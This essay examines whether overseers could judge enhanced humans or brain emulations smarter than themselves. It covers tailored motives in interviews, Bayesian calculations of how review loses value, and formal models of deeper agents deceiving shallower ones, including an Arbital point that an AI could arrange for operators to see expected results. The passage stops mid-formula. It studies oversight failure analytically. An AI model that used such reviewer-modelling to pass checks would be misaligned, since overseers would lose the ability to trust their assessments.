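# Enhanced human minds that model and manage their overseers

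## Enhanced human minds and the people who would oversee them

An enhanced mind is one that began as human and is far more intelligent than the people who must decide whether to trust it. It could belong to someone with selected or edited genes or a brain implant. It could also be an emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A "human-derived mind" is any mind of these kinds, however much or little it has been enhanced. The overseers of such a mind are the people or bodies with the task and the power to judge and restrict it.

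Nobody has yet made an enhanced mind. Employers, parole boards and security vetters already judge people who have a fair idea of what their judges hope to hear. An enhanced mind would understand this better, perhaps well enough to predict each judge's reaction, and it is unclear how reliable their judgments would then be.

### Genes, implants and emulations

Only the genetic route has paying customers. A fertility clinic produces several embryos, a company reads their DNA, and a statistical model adds up the small effects of very many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts where the future child would fall on some trait. The parents then choose an embryo. The US startup Nucleus Genomics sells such predictions for IQ. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company's latest model gives an expected difference of 14.3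 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. This is a calculated figure, as no one has followed up children chosen this way. The gain grows slowly with more embryos. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so on the company's own figures, choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the expected gain to roughly 12 points. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that the method lacks the evidence to be a clinical service. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The company said it would appeal.

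Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly. Carl Zimmer reported in the New York Times in June 2026 that Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University had altered two genes in early human embryos with base editing, which replaces single DNA letters without cutting out a segment. The researchers saw none of the extensive damage that the older CRISPR method had caused in their 2020 experiments, but the edit missed some cells, leaving embryos with a mixture of altered and unaltered cells. Egli guessed that one might combine three, four or five edits in an embryo. Intelligence involves thousands of variants, so five edits would have very little effect on it. US law is another obstacle. Ashley Smart's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), published in Undark, describes a rider on federal spending bills that effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited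 embryo. Origin Genomics, the startup profiled in Rob Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), says it aims to repair disease genes.

Large gains would need something stronger. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, sets out the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Laboratories might run many rounds of selection on cells in a dish, pick out favourable chromosomes, or edit stem cells heavily, and then make a baby from the result. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so they correlate with IQ at one third or more. He estimates that raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The main bottleneck is epigenetic, because a cell made in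 a laboratory lacks the right chemical state for healthy development, and nobody fully understands how to give it that state. The blogger Beren, in a 2025 essay on enhanced humans as an alternative to AI, also points out that people deep in the tails of the distribution are too few to study, so no one can check whether the genetic effects keep adding up at those extremes.

Brain implants would work by adding connections, either between a brain and a computer or between brain tissue and brain tissue. Benson-Tilsen has more hope for tissue-to-tissue links, because nobody knows how to write code that does something useful for a brain in the middle of a hard thought. These links would use millions of electrodes to connect distant areas of one brain, or many thousands to connect two people. He thinks a major effect on problem-solving would take a million or more connections. When he wrote, in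 October 2024, implants had fewer than 10,000, and electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. The implants that companies such as Neuralink have put into people are medical devices meant to restore lost abilities, for example by letting a paralysed person move a cursor, and they don't raise general intelligence.

No one has emulated a human brain. To do so, scientists would scan a brain, model how its neurons behave and run the model on a computer, where engineers could speed it up, copy it and test changes. Benson-Tilsen considers this the hardest and riskiest route because it must build a working mind from nothing, while the others start with a working brain. He writes that researchers partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know very little about the slower processes, over about five seconds, that thinking also needs.

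### Why some people want such minds

The best-known proposal comes from two AI-risk researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a companion text to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want augmented researchers to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI with the goals its makers intended. They believe that the problem has a solution, but that present-day researchers cannot tell a real one from an attractive mistake. They compare this situation to that of alchemists, who felt close to making gold and had no reliable inner sign that they were wrong. Chemists could learn from failed experiments, but in their view a failed superintelligence kills everyone, so the first attempt has to work. They cite Einstein as evidence that a mind can sometimes find the right answer from slight clues, since he reached general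 relativity long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. People one or two steps beyond him, they suggest, might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting success where none was coming.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this plan makes sense only after governments have halted AI development, and they explicitly rule out pursuing it during an AI race. After the halt, the augmented researchers would need years or decades.

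Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the more popular idea of handing alignment research to AI, partly because no one could check whether an AI's proposal was safe. But ordinary people could not check an augmented researcher's proposal by following its reasoning either, so the plan requires them to trust the researcher rather than the work. The two accept this because they think modestly augmented humans pose no major alignment problem of their own.

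Benson-Tilsen defends a broader programme of strong amplification, by which he means gains of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), short for human intelligence amplification and existential risk, he applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would surely not lower the risk from AI, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He also argues that extra intelligence favours someone who needs a good outcome on the first attempt, and so has to understand the problem beforehand, over someone who only wants a large effect and can fail and try again.

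He is also one of the more thorough critics of his own position. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) is a long list of ways amplification might backfire, not all of which he believes. One entry is a direct reply to the reversal test. The present level of intelligence could be special, because schools, laws and habits of trust have adapted to the people who now exist. Benson-Tilsen writes that society might be worse at instilling values in amplified people, punishing them and "detecting when they are mistaken / lying / deceiving / overconfident", which would make the overseers' job harder.

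### How large the gap might be

For an overseer, the size of an enhancement matters less than the resulting gap in intelligence between overseer and enhanced person. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Thirty extra points would take an average person to 130, a level that about one person in 44 already reaches, so it would be easy to staff an oversight panel with people who match it. If a leading scientist gained the same thirty points, there would be no equals to put on the panel.

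The researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would be a step or two past Einstein or John von Neumann, which puts them at this lower end of the scale. Benson-Tilsen aims for a similar level, with many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which chance would produce once in a trillion births. Such a person would still have one body and as many hours in the day as anyone else, and would have grown up among people who had known other brilliant children.

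Beren considers something much larger, a population bred through repeated rounds of embryo selection and editing, with IQs "potentially up into the 300s or higher". That figure is an extrapolation, because IQ tests score people against other people and nobody scores 300. The essay roughly estimates $100,000 per child, so a trillion dollars, about the scale of spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million children a year. Beren allows 15 to 30 years to develop the missing technologies, including artificial wombs and eggs grown from other cells, and at least 20 more for the children to grow up. The essay's total is 40 to 50 years before such a population could transform science and the economy. The economy would have come to depend on this generation's work, so its overseers could hardly dismiss it the way a panel turns down a candidate.

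An emulation can have an advantage over its overseers without having a higher IQ. If an ordinary person's emulation ran at a hundred times normal speed, an hour's break in an interview would give it about four days to prepare. Engineers might also alter the emulation, making it less clear that it still counts as human. Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift, in which a human-like mind ends up with changed values, is a much greater danger for emulations than for the other routes to enhancement. The deeper brain structures that carry much of what a person cares about are more varied than the cortex and harder to model, and developers would fill many gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work. An argument that overseers can safely judge a slightly superhuman physicist therefore does not apply to a fast, edited emulation of the same physicist.

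### Who the overseers would be

Benson-Tilsen assumes amplification would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In that case the first overseers are parents and schools, who can withhold money, teaching, privacy and company. They lose most of this power when the child turns eighteen, about when an enhanced mind would begin to matter to people outside home and school.

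The directors of a project like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose could refuse to appoint a candidate, or could appoint her but withhold laboratory access, computing power, staff or the authority to act on her own conclusions. If the enhancement came in stages, they could also withhold the next stage.

Regulators mostly have power over whether enhanced people come to exist. The American rider on edited embryos is one example, and in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Tetsuya Ishii (2026) urges policymakers to consider also prohibiting selection by polygenic score. Such a ban no longer has any effect on a child once she is born, although a regulator could still refuse a licence to the project that wants to hire her.

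The operators of an emulation have by far the most power of these overseers. They decide how fast it runs, how much memory it gets, whom it can talk to and whether anyone may copy it, and they can switch it off. But operators, like parents and directors, have to decide to use their power, and an enhanced mind that wanted more freedom could try to influence those decisions without tampering with the controls.

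### A candidate and her panel

Suppose a project could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, and a panel of three must decide whether an enhanced woman should run it. They read her record, telephone former colleagues and interview her for a day. All of this is review, which means any procedure overseers use to decide whether to trust a mind, including tests and audits. The panel is looking for certain failure modes, which are recurrent ways a mind goes wrong. She might come to abuse the power they give her, or grow so sure of her own judgment that she stops listening.

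One of them asks why she wants the job. She replies that she isn't sure she does, that her ambition worries her, and that she would like a deputy with the power to stop the work. Her answer impresses all three, as she expected it would after reading everything they have published.

Her reasons are tailored motives, meaning that she shows them because she expects the panel to approve. They may also be true. Someone who fears her own ambition has good cause to mention it to people who care about ambition, and honest applicants choose among their true reasons all the time. The panel may therefore have no lie to catch, but it should worry that a candidate with quite different reasons could have given the same reply. An answer should raise the panel's confidence only to the extent that a trustworthy candidate is more likely to give it than an untrustworthy one. The panel learns nothing from the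 question if both kinds of candidate can work out which answer it hopes for, because both will give that answer.

No one can run this interview with a real enhanced mind, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models of agents that reason about one another can show what follows when one side models the other better, but they don't show how closely real people fit them. In some historical cases, ordinary people outmanoeuvred the officials reviewing them with little or no advantage in intelligence. Those cases give a rough minimum for what an enhanced mind could do, but the sample is biased because a deception usually enters the record only after it has failed. Psychologists have also measured how well people detect lies, guess each other's thoughts and predict each other's choices. Their subjects all fall within the normal human range, so any figure for a mind at IQ 200 is an extrapolation. If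 skill at reading people rises only weakly with IQ inside that range, the case for worry would depend more on speed, preparation and patience than on insight into other minds.

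## The argument that familiar human failings make these minds safe to watch

The main argument that overseers could cope with an enhanced mind is that it would still be human, and people have long experience of how humans go wrong. Alexey Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using an emulated person to guard against more dangerous kinds of AI. It lists this among an emulation's attractions: "We know typical human failure modes and know how to deal with them."

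Turchin's claim concerns the legibility of human failure modes, meaning the degree to which observers can recognise, from outside, the ways in which human minds go wrong. As an argument that an enhanced mind would be safe to watch, it has five steps:

1. An enhanced human keeps human drives.
2. Human drives go wrong in a known set of ways, such as ambition, greed, resentment and self-justification.
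3. Observers can recognise these from a person's conduct.
4. They can still do so when the person is more intelligent than they are.
5. Overseers would therefore see trouble in time.

People who argue this way mostly defend the claims about drives and failings. They offer much less support for the claim about a more intelligent person, and the conclusion depends on that claim.

### Whether the drives stay human

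In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, and that the smartest people alive share everyone else's basic prosocial motives. This is very plausible for embryo selection, because a clinic can only choose among ordinary genetic variants that the parents already carry. The case for emulations is similar but weaker. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adapts it from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A copy of a whole brain would probably start with motives like the original's, but they might not last in a digital environment so unlike the one where the original grew up.

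The doubts grow with the size of the alteration. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, points out how little it takes to change a person. SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a one-amino-acid difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. If engineers got the rules for how synapses change slightly wrong, the emulation would probably resemble someone on long-term medication, still recognisable but with an altered personality. The memo considers making someone much more intelligent a far larger intervention than any of these. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, thinks emulations would probably improve humanity's chances with AI, but warns that once people start editing them, "the brains can become inhuman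 fast".

Having human drives also does not by itself make a mind benevolent. Roger Dearnaley's essay on the ethics of emulated people, *3. Uploading*, disputes the assumption that anyone with human values must be aligned with them. Stalin had human desires, but that is different from caring about other people's desires, which Dearnaley observes is unusual enough to have its own name, love. Beren raises the same objection about enhanced people in general, who would inherit drives for power, pleasure and status that often set individuals against the common good. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that shared drives will make augmented researchers benevolent. The legibility argument depends on a weaker claim, that any bad motives will take a form overseers know.

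### A list made from ordinary people

Turchin lists what could go wrong with an emulated person, and nearly all of it is familiar. People tend to abuse power and to become corrupt or addicted to pleasure. They can conceive of revolt and treason. Their moods change, some develop manias, and an emulation might also feel like a prisoner or a slave. He replies that bad behaviour is not the default in humans, and that operators could test for faults and compensate for them with simpler AI tools placed around the emulation.

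This knowledge comes from observing people with ordinary abilities and, mostly, ordinary means. Turchin notes that hoarders and others with a mania do limited harm mainly because they have limited resources. Nobody knows what such a mania would look like in someone who ran a large research programme.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen raises a related worry, that extra intelligence without extra wisdom might turn a mild fault into a serious one. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. He suggests that very intelligent people could become overconfident simply from being the smartest around, particularly about when they may break a norm, and that persecution could make them antisocial or reckless. These possibilities are easy to believe because ordinary people already behave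 this way, and they differ from the known failings more in scale than in kind.

Emulations could also have opportunities that no human has had. Salamon observes that copies of one person would have fewer problems coordinating, and that a clan of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. Overseers know from history that human conspiracies often collapse because the members quarrel or one of them talks, but they have no experience of a conspiracy among copies.

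### How much conduct reveals

Colleagues often notice when someone starts to avoid audits, take credit for other people's work or treat every critic as an enemy. But the same behaviour can have an innocent cause, and many people hide it. Dearnaley cites locks and law enforcement as proof that humans are not aligned with one another. These are good evidence that people know about theft but poor evidence that they can recognise a thief, because someone who could do that reliably would have less use for a lock. He adds that in most jurisdictions police clear up a shockingly low share of crimes less serious than murder.

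Beren's objection also applies to humans without enhancement. He writes that we already know intelligent sociopaths can scheme, carry out complex betrayals and coups, and "play the training game", which means behaving as their trainers want for as long as it benefits them. Milder versions are common, as when pupils who think a lesson is propaganda learn the opposite of what the teacher intended. These examples don't show how often people scheme or succeed at it, and successful schemers are more memorable than failed ones. But they do show that a motive isn't visible just because it is human.

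When observers recognise a failing, they use their familiarity with people in one of three ways, and the person they are watching can influence each to a different degree.

An overseer can judge a candidate's feelings by imagining herself in the candidate's place. For example, she asks what she would feel if she had twice lost a promotion to a rival, and concludes that the candidate is probably resentful. This is quick and needs no theory, because the overseer uses her own mind as the model. But much of what she knows about the situation comes from the candidate, who can describe it so that the innocent explanation seems the natural one. The overseer can also imagine only the temptations that would occur to her. If the candidate has noticed that a dull clause in a supply contract would give her control of the laboratory, an overseer who hasn't noticed this won't imagine being tempted by it.

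An overseer can use historical base rates, which show how often people in a similar position went wrong, such as how many treasurers stole when nobody checked the accounts. The candidate cannot change past cases, but she can influence which group the panel compares her with, perhaps by presenting a request for sole control as normal for the founder of a laboratory. The recorded rates are also too low, because they leave out everyone who stole and escaped notice, and no records exist for enhanced people.

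Rules can be built around known temptations. A society requires two signatures on a large cheque because its founders knew about embezzlement. The bank clerk who applies the rule doesn't have to judge the treasurer, so her charm makes no difference to him. She can still ask for an exception, propose a new rule or look for a route to the money that the founders didn't foresee, but getting somebody's consent or finding a real gap is usually harder than making a good impression.

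Interviews rely mainly on imagination, which is the method that the candidate can steer most easily.

### When the observed person is the more intelligent one

People see faults in those cleverer than themselves. A professor's vanity may be obvious to students who can't follow the lectures. Goals are often simpler than the reasoning that serves them, so an observer may know what a smarter agent wants without being able to predict its exact choices (Vingean unpredictability). Intelligence might also do little to make someone better at hiding and pretending.

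Criminologists have studied a related question, whether intelligent offenders are better at avoiding the police. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-olds with a police record for delinquency, delinquents of the same age without one, and a group with no history of delinquency. The two delinquent groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored below the third group, so the police did not seem to be missing the cleverer offenders. But Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, used an American survey that followed adolescents into adulthood and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest.

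The criminologist J. C. Oleson studied people with much higher IQs. According to Rutgers' review of his book *Criminal Genius*, offenders with IQs of 130 or more were arrested, prosecuted, tried and sentenced at lower rates than other offenders. Better behaviour does not obviously explain this, because his 465 high-IQ respondents, whose IQs averaged about 149, reported more offending than the 756 controls, who averaged about 115.

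These findings are some evidence that detection gets harder as intelligence rises, but they don't show how quickly. They also concern whether police connect a person with an act, which depends partly on money, neighbourhood and lawyers, whereas a panel would be judging character. Still, they give little support to the claim that recognition works equally well at every level of intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen thinks society might be worse at spotting enhanced people's lies because they would fall outside the range of people on whom it learned to detect lying. They would differ because of who chooses enhancement, the method used, or the intelligence itself. He adds that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members express the same views and check each other's flaws less, while everyone else trusts them too much. An overseer who hoped to use one enhanced person to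 read another would then learn less than she expected.

Early advocates of emulations mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that emulations are no more intelligent than their overseers. Turchin writes that an emulation's intelligence "is not above human", and that a group of people could therefore follow its logic and actions. He guesses that running it a thousand times faster would multiply its performance only by about the logarithm of a thousand, which is three or seven depending on the base. Even so, at that speed it would have a great deal of time to prepare during any break in an interview. The first emulations might be slower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times real time with current connections between chips.

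Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI, and argues that developers could therefore build more of the safety arrangements in advance. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests that long experience of human intelligence may make emulations easier to understand. Both claims are relative, and an emulation could be better understood than other AI and still deceive its overseers. The 2026 memo doubts that emulations would be better understood, because developers see much more of an AI's internal states than of a person's and would have put far more effort into testing it. It also doubts that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such extremely unusual circumstances.

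Dearnaley accepts that societies know how to keep people of ordinary ability in order. He thinks those methods stop working once a corruptible person has even mildly superhuman abilities, and that only a more intelligent legal system, run by an aligned AI, could then catch and convict offenders. He wants that system to be at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation. IQ scores can't show that one mind is twice as smart as another, so the figure means little, but his general claim is that ordinary overseers would not be enough.

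Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problems of managing augmented researchers to be tractable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They don't say that ordinary people could read a much more intelligent person, and each condition makes overseers less dependent on doing so. Overseers can assess altruism while the candidate is still roughly their equal, slow enhancement limits how much changes between assessments, and an institution's rules apply even to people nobody can read.

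The two concede that this would not necessarily be easy and that worry about a power grab is entirely reasonable. A further weakness is that their plan requires altruism to be visible before enhancement begins. Nobody can observe altruism in an embryo, and an adult volunteer who knows the directors are looking for it could fake it.

### Seeing it in time

Even when people recognize a failing correctly, they may do so too late. Enhanced children would give some warning, because society would have ten or twenty years to watch the first of them grow up. Beren counts this as one of the few advantages of the genetic route. But children have little power to abuse, so observers would learn more about their temper and honesty in those years than about how ambitious they would be in office.

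Overseers must also be willing to act on what they see. Beren asks what anyone would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300 who were plotting to take over. He considers execution, life imprisonment and compulsory re-education, and thinks they all lead quickly to dystopia. With those choices, overseers would have a strong motive to find an innocent explanation and wait. But if they wait, someone who has already begun to abuse her position may resist removal much harder than she would have a year earlier. Dearnaley remarks that dictators almost never retire, because by then they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

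### What a pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on recognition across the gap in intelligence. Suppose that one candidate in ten is untrustworthy and that honest candidates pass a review 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are honest and 855 of those pass. If untrustworthy candidates pass at a rate *q*, then Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who has passed is untrustworthy:

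0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9 × 0.95)

| Untrustworthy candidates who pass (*q*) | Untrustworthy among all who pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 885 | 3.4% | 60.9% |
| 94% | 94 of 949 | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| 98% | 98 of 953 | 10.3% | 4.3% |

If ordinary untrustworthy candidates pass the review 30% of the time, a pass cuts the risk that a candidate is untrustworthy from 10% to about 3.4%, and a fail is a serious warning. If enhancement raises their pass rate to 94%, the panel learns almost nothing from a pass. At 98%, untrustworthy candidates pass more often than honest ones, who sometimes say something awkward, so a pass becomes slight evidence against the person. The panel would then do better to choose from the 47 candidates it rejected, since only two of them are untrustworthy.

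The candidates' human drives and failings stay the same throughout this example, and only their ability to get through the review changes.

More reviews would not help much. At a pass rate of 94%, the panel would need 109 independent reviews to reduce the risk as much as a single review does at a rate of 30%, and only about one honest candidate in 270 would pass them all. The reviews also would not be independent, because the same person would bring the same skill to each.

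The panel doesn't know *q*. It can estimate the rate only from people who passed and later turned out badly, and the most skilful of them may never be found out. If the panel uses the 30% figure for ordinary candidates, it will believe the risk is 3.4% when it is 9.9%. If it thinks the two rates are equally likely, it should use their average, 62%, which gives a risk of about 6.8%. So even reviewers who only suspect that enhancement helps candidates pass should trust the result much less.

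### Knowing that power corrupts

When a pass carries no information, the panel still knows from the base rate that one candidate in ten is untrustworthy, although it cannot tell which one. "Power tends to corrupt" likewise describes a tendency across many people, and nobody has to detect corruption in a particular person to act on it.

How the panel should use it depends on the stakes. At a risk of 3.4%, a panel weighing expected benefit against expected harm should appoint someone only if a bad appointment would do less than about 28 times as much harm as a good one would do good. At 9.9%, the limit is about nine times. A project that could cause a catastrophe far exceeds both limits, so the panel should give no one sole control, however well she interviews. The woman in the earlier example asked for a deputy with the power to stop the work. The panel should require such a deputy for every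 candidate and choose the deputy itself.

The historical base rate is uncertain. Dearnaley writes that almost no autocrats have been anything like well aligned with their citizens' interests, but he allows that autocrats may be a biased sample. Perhaps people who want power for bad reasons are more likely to get it. If so, a panel could lower its risk by preferring reluctant candidates, but untrustworthy candidates would soon learn to seem reluctant.

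Or perhaps power changes people who were decent when they took it. Beren thinks power and wealth tend to corrupt people over time, and Dearnaley fears that even someone very moral might become an autocrat who micromanages other people's lives. In that case, the candidate may answer every question truthfully, and even interviewers who were better at reading people would not detect the problem before the appointment, because it would not yet exist.

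Withholding power protects overseers in both cases, but they lose whatever an honest candidate would have done with that power, and on these figures nine in ten candidates are honest. This loss is especially large for the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because if augmented researchers could not act without approval, the plan would again depend on ordinary people judging designs they cannot follow.

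## How the side with the deeper model deceives without being noticed

Overseers who cannot follow an enhanced researcher's designs will also struggle to predict how she behaves when they review her. They may know what she wants without knowing what she will do to get it, a problem called Vingean unpredictability. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who considered writing about the first human with amplified intelligence but never did. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

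### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted them. They did know that it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would succeed as they improved it.

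A surprising move is also less likely to be a mistake when a strong player makes it than when a beginner does. If Deep Blue gives up a rook for no apparent reason, the spectators have probably missed something. Overseers should likewise be slow to dismiss an enhanced candidate's odd answer as a mistake.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

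This rules out predicting every decision, but a panel could manage with much less. A novice can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts of a smarter agent can beat chance. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that anyone could work out Deep Blue's moves with pencil and paper, given long enough. So the principle applies to people who have to predict within a reasonable time, which is mildly encouraging for overseers who have months.

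The larger problem for a review is that the outcome overseers can predict doesn't help them choose between honest and dishonest candidates. Spectators at a chess match mainly want to know who will win, so a forecast that Deep Blue will win is useful to them. Overseers can also be confident that a sufficiently capable candidate will pass if she wants to. But an honest candidate may want to pass because she would like to do the work, and a dishonest one because she would like the power, so the same forecast would be correct for both.

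### Options nobody on the panel has considered

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, so the program is uncontainable for her on the board, although she knows it won't knock the board over. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable, because an ordinary person can learn to play perfectly and force a draw. An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter, if it searches among options that people tend to overlook.

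People in a contest usually have more options than its rules suggest. The short note *real is rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, such as choosing a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying her, or bribing her with candy. Similarly, an interview panel might keep its questions secret to prevent rehearsed answers, but never consider that the candidate had spent the previous year influencing what people in the field thought worth asking.

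*Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" when its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and when its known rules don't let people easily say that some outcome is impossible. The note rates the human brain as much richer than chess. An interview seems to meet both conditions, because nobody can list everything a person might say in a day, and psychologists know of no law that stops a careful reviewer from being talked into misplaced trust.

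Some strategies might be unrecognisable even to someone who saw them in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. She might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but if someone showed her the plans for an air conditioner, she would have no reason to expect the machine to produce cold air, because she doesn't know how pressure affects temperature. The same entry argues that we should expect such strategies in psychology, because the subject is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the ways of exploiting people discovered so far were often surprising.

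That is a good reason not to rule out unknown methods of persuasion, but it is weak evidence that powerful ones exist. Salespeople, fraudsters and spies have long had strong incentives to look for them, and may already have found most of the ones that work well. An enhanced candidate could also do a great deal with familiar methods. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that an AI with a realistic model of human psychology could guess which results its operators expect and arrange for them to see those results. A person with a good enough model of her reviewers could do the same.

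### Beliefs about beliefs

Researchers who study this kind of guessing with formal models mainly measure depth of mentalising, the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" an agent can reason through. A candidate who asks herself what a reviewer believes about her reasons one layer deeper than a reviewer who only asks what the candidate wants. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), the deeper layers are especially useful in negotiations that are unpredictable or where the parties have incomplete information. A review is similar because the candidate knows her motives and the panel doesn't.

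The standard model builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world. In a well-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen for growls, which it hears on the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, it should open a door rather than listen only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl raises its confidence from 50% to 85%, which isn't enough, and a second growl on the same side raises it to about 97%.

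In a two-agent version of the problem, another agent faces the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger is placed at random again, and the earlier growls no longer help to locate it. Each agent would benefit from knowing what the other is about to do, but an ordinary POMDP can treat the other's actions only as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, solve this with the interactive POMDP, in which each agent also has beliefs about what the other wants, observes and believes. They assume that neither agent can look into the other's mind or alter it directly, so a deceiver in this framework can change the other's beliefs only by doing something the other can observe.

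Beliefs about beliefs could continue without end, and no computer could finish the calculation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a version that stops at a fixed level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) puts the rule compactly. With the subscripts written in brackets, it is:

*IS*(*i*, *l*) = *S* × *M*(*j*, *l* − 1)

Here *IS*(*i*, *l*) is the set of situations that agent *i*, reasoning at level *l*, considers possible. *S* is the set of physical states, such as the tiger's position. *M*(*j*, *l* − 1) is the set of possible models of the other agent *j*, none of them deeper than level *l* − 1. The multiplication sign means that agent *i* considers every combination of a physical state and a model. At level 0 only *S* is left, and agent *i* again treats *j* as noise.

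An agent at level *k* can therefore represent others only up to level *k* − 1. This limit avoids the problem of self-reference. If a reviewer tried to build a complete model of a candidate who had a complete model of her, her model would have to contain the candidate's model, which would have to contain the model she was still building. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which concern the limits of formal systems and computers. Stopping at a fixed level makes the calculation possible, but they warn that the resulting agents "could fail to predict the strategy of a more sophisticated opponent".

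An agent that cannot represent a deeper agent does not notice this gap in its understanding. It interprets the deeper agent's behavior as that of a shallower agent it can represent, usually the one most likely to have acted that way. The deeper agent can predict this mistake and exploit it.

Minds that think about each other can also be modelled without a hierarchy of levels. A player who learns by Bayes' rule will eventually predict the others if she starts by giving some probability to the strategies they are using. Game theorists call this starting condition a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and the fuller *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) construct a large class of strategies in which players of equal power can all have a grain of truth about one another.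 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes idealised agents whose mutual understanding has no deepest level.

All of these agents depend on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. A real computer can only approximate the oracle's answers, and although the approximations get closer over time, there is no way to tell how close they are. The results suggest that two equally powerful minds could in principle understand each other fully. They are much less useful to overseers, who face a mind more powerful than their own.

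### A deception in twelve rounds

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when one agent reasons more deeply than the other. The agents are computer programs, and their "beliefs" are sets of probabilities. They play 12 rounds of the iterated ultimatum game. In each round the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from nothing to all of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything that round.

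The receiver assumes that it is facing one of three simple senders, none of which thinks about the receiver's beliefs.

| Type of sender | How it makes offers | Receiver's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every offer from 0 to 1 is equally likely | Accept everything, since refusing changes nothing |
| Low threshold | Starts near 0, raises its offer after a refusal, wants to keep more than 0.1 | Refuse until the offers stop improving enough |
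| High threshold | The same, but wants to keep more than 0.5 | The same |

After each offer, the receiver updates its belief about the sender by Bayes' rule. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

*p*(*ψ* | *h*ₜ₋₁) ∝ *P*(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *ψ*, *r*ₜ₋₁) × *p*(*ψ* | *h*ₜ₋₂)

- *ψ* is a type of sender, such as "random".
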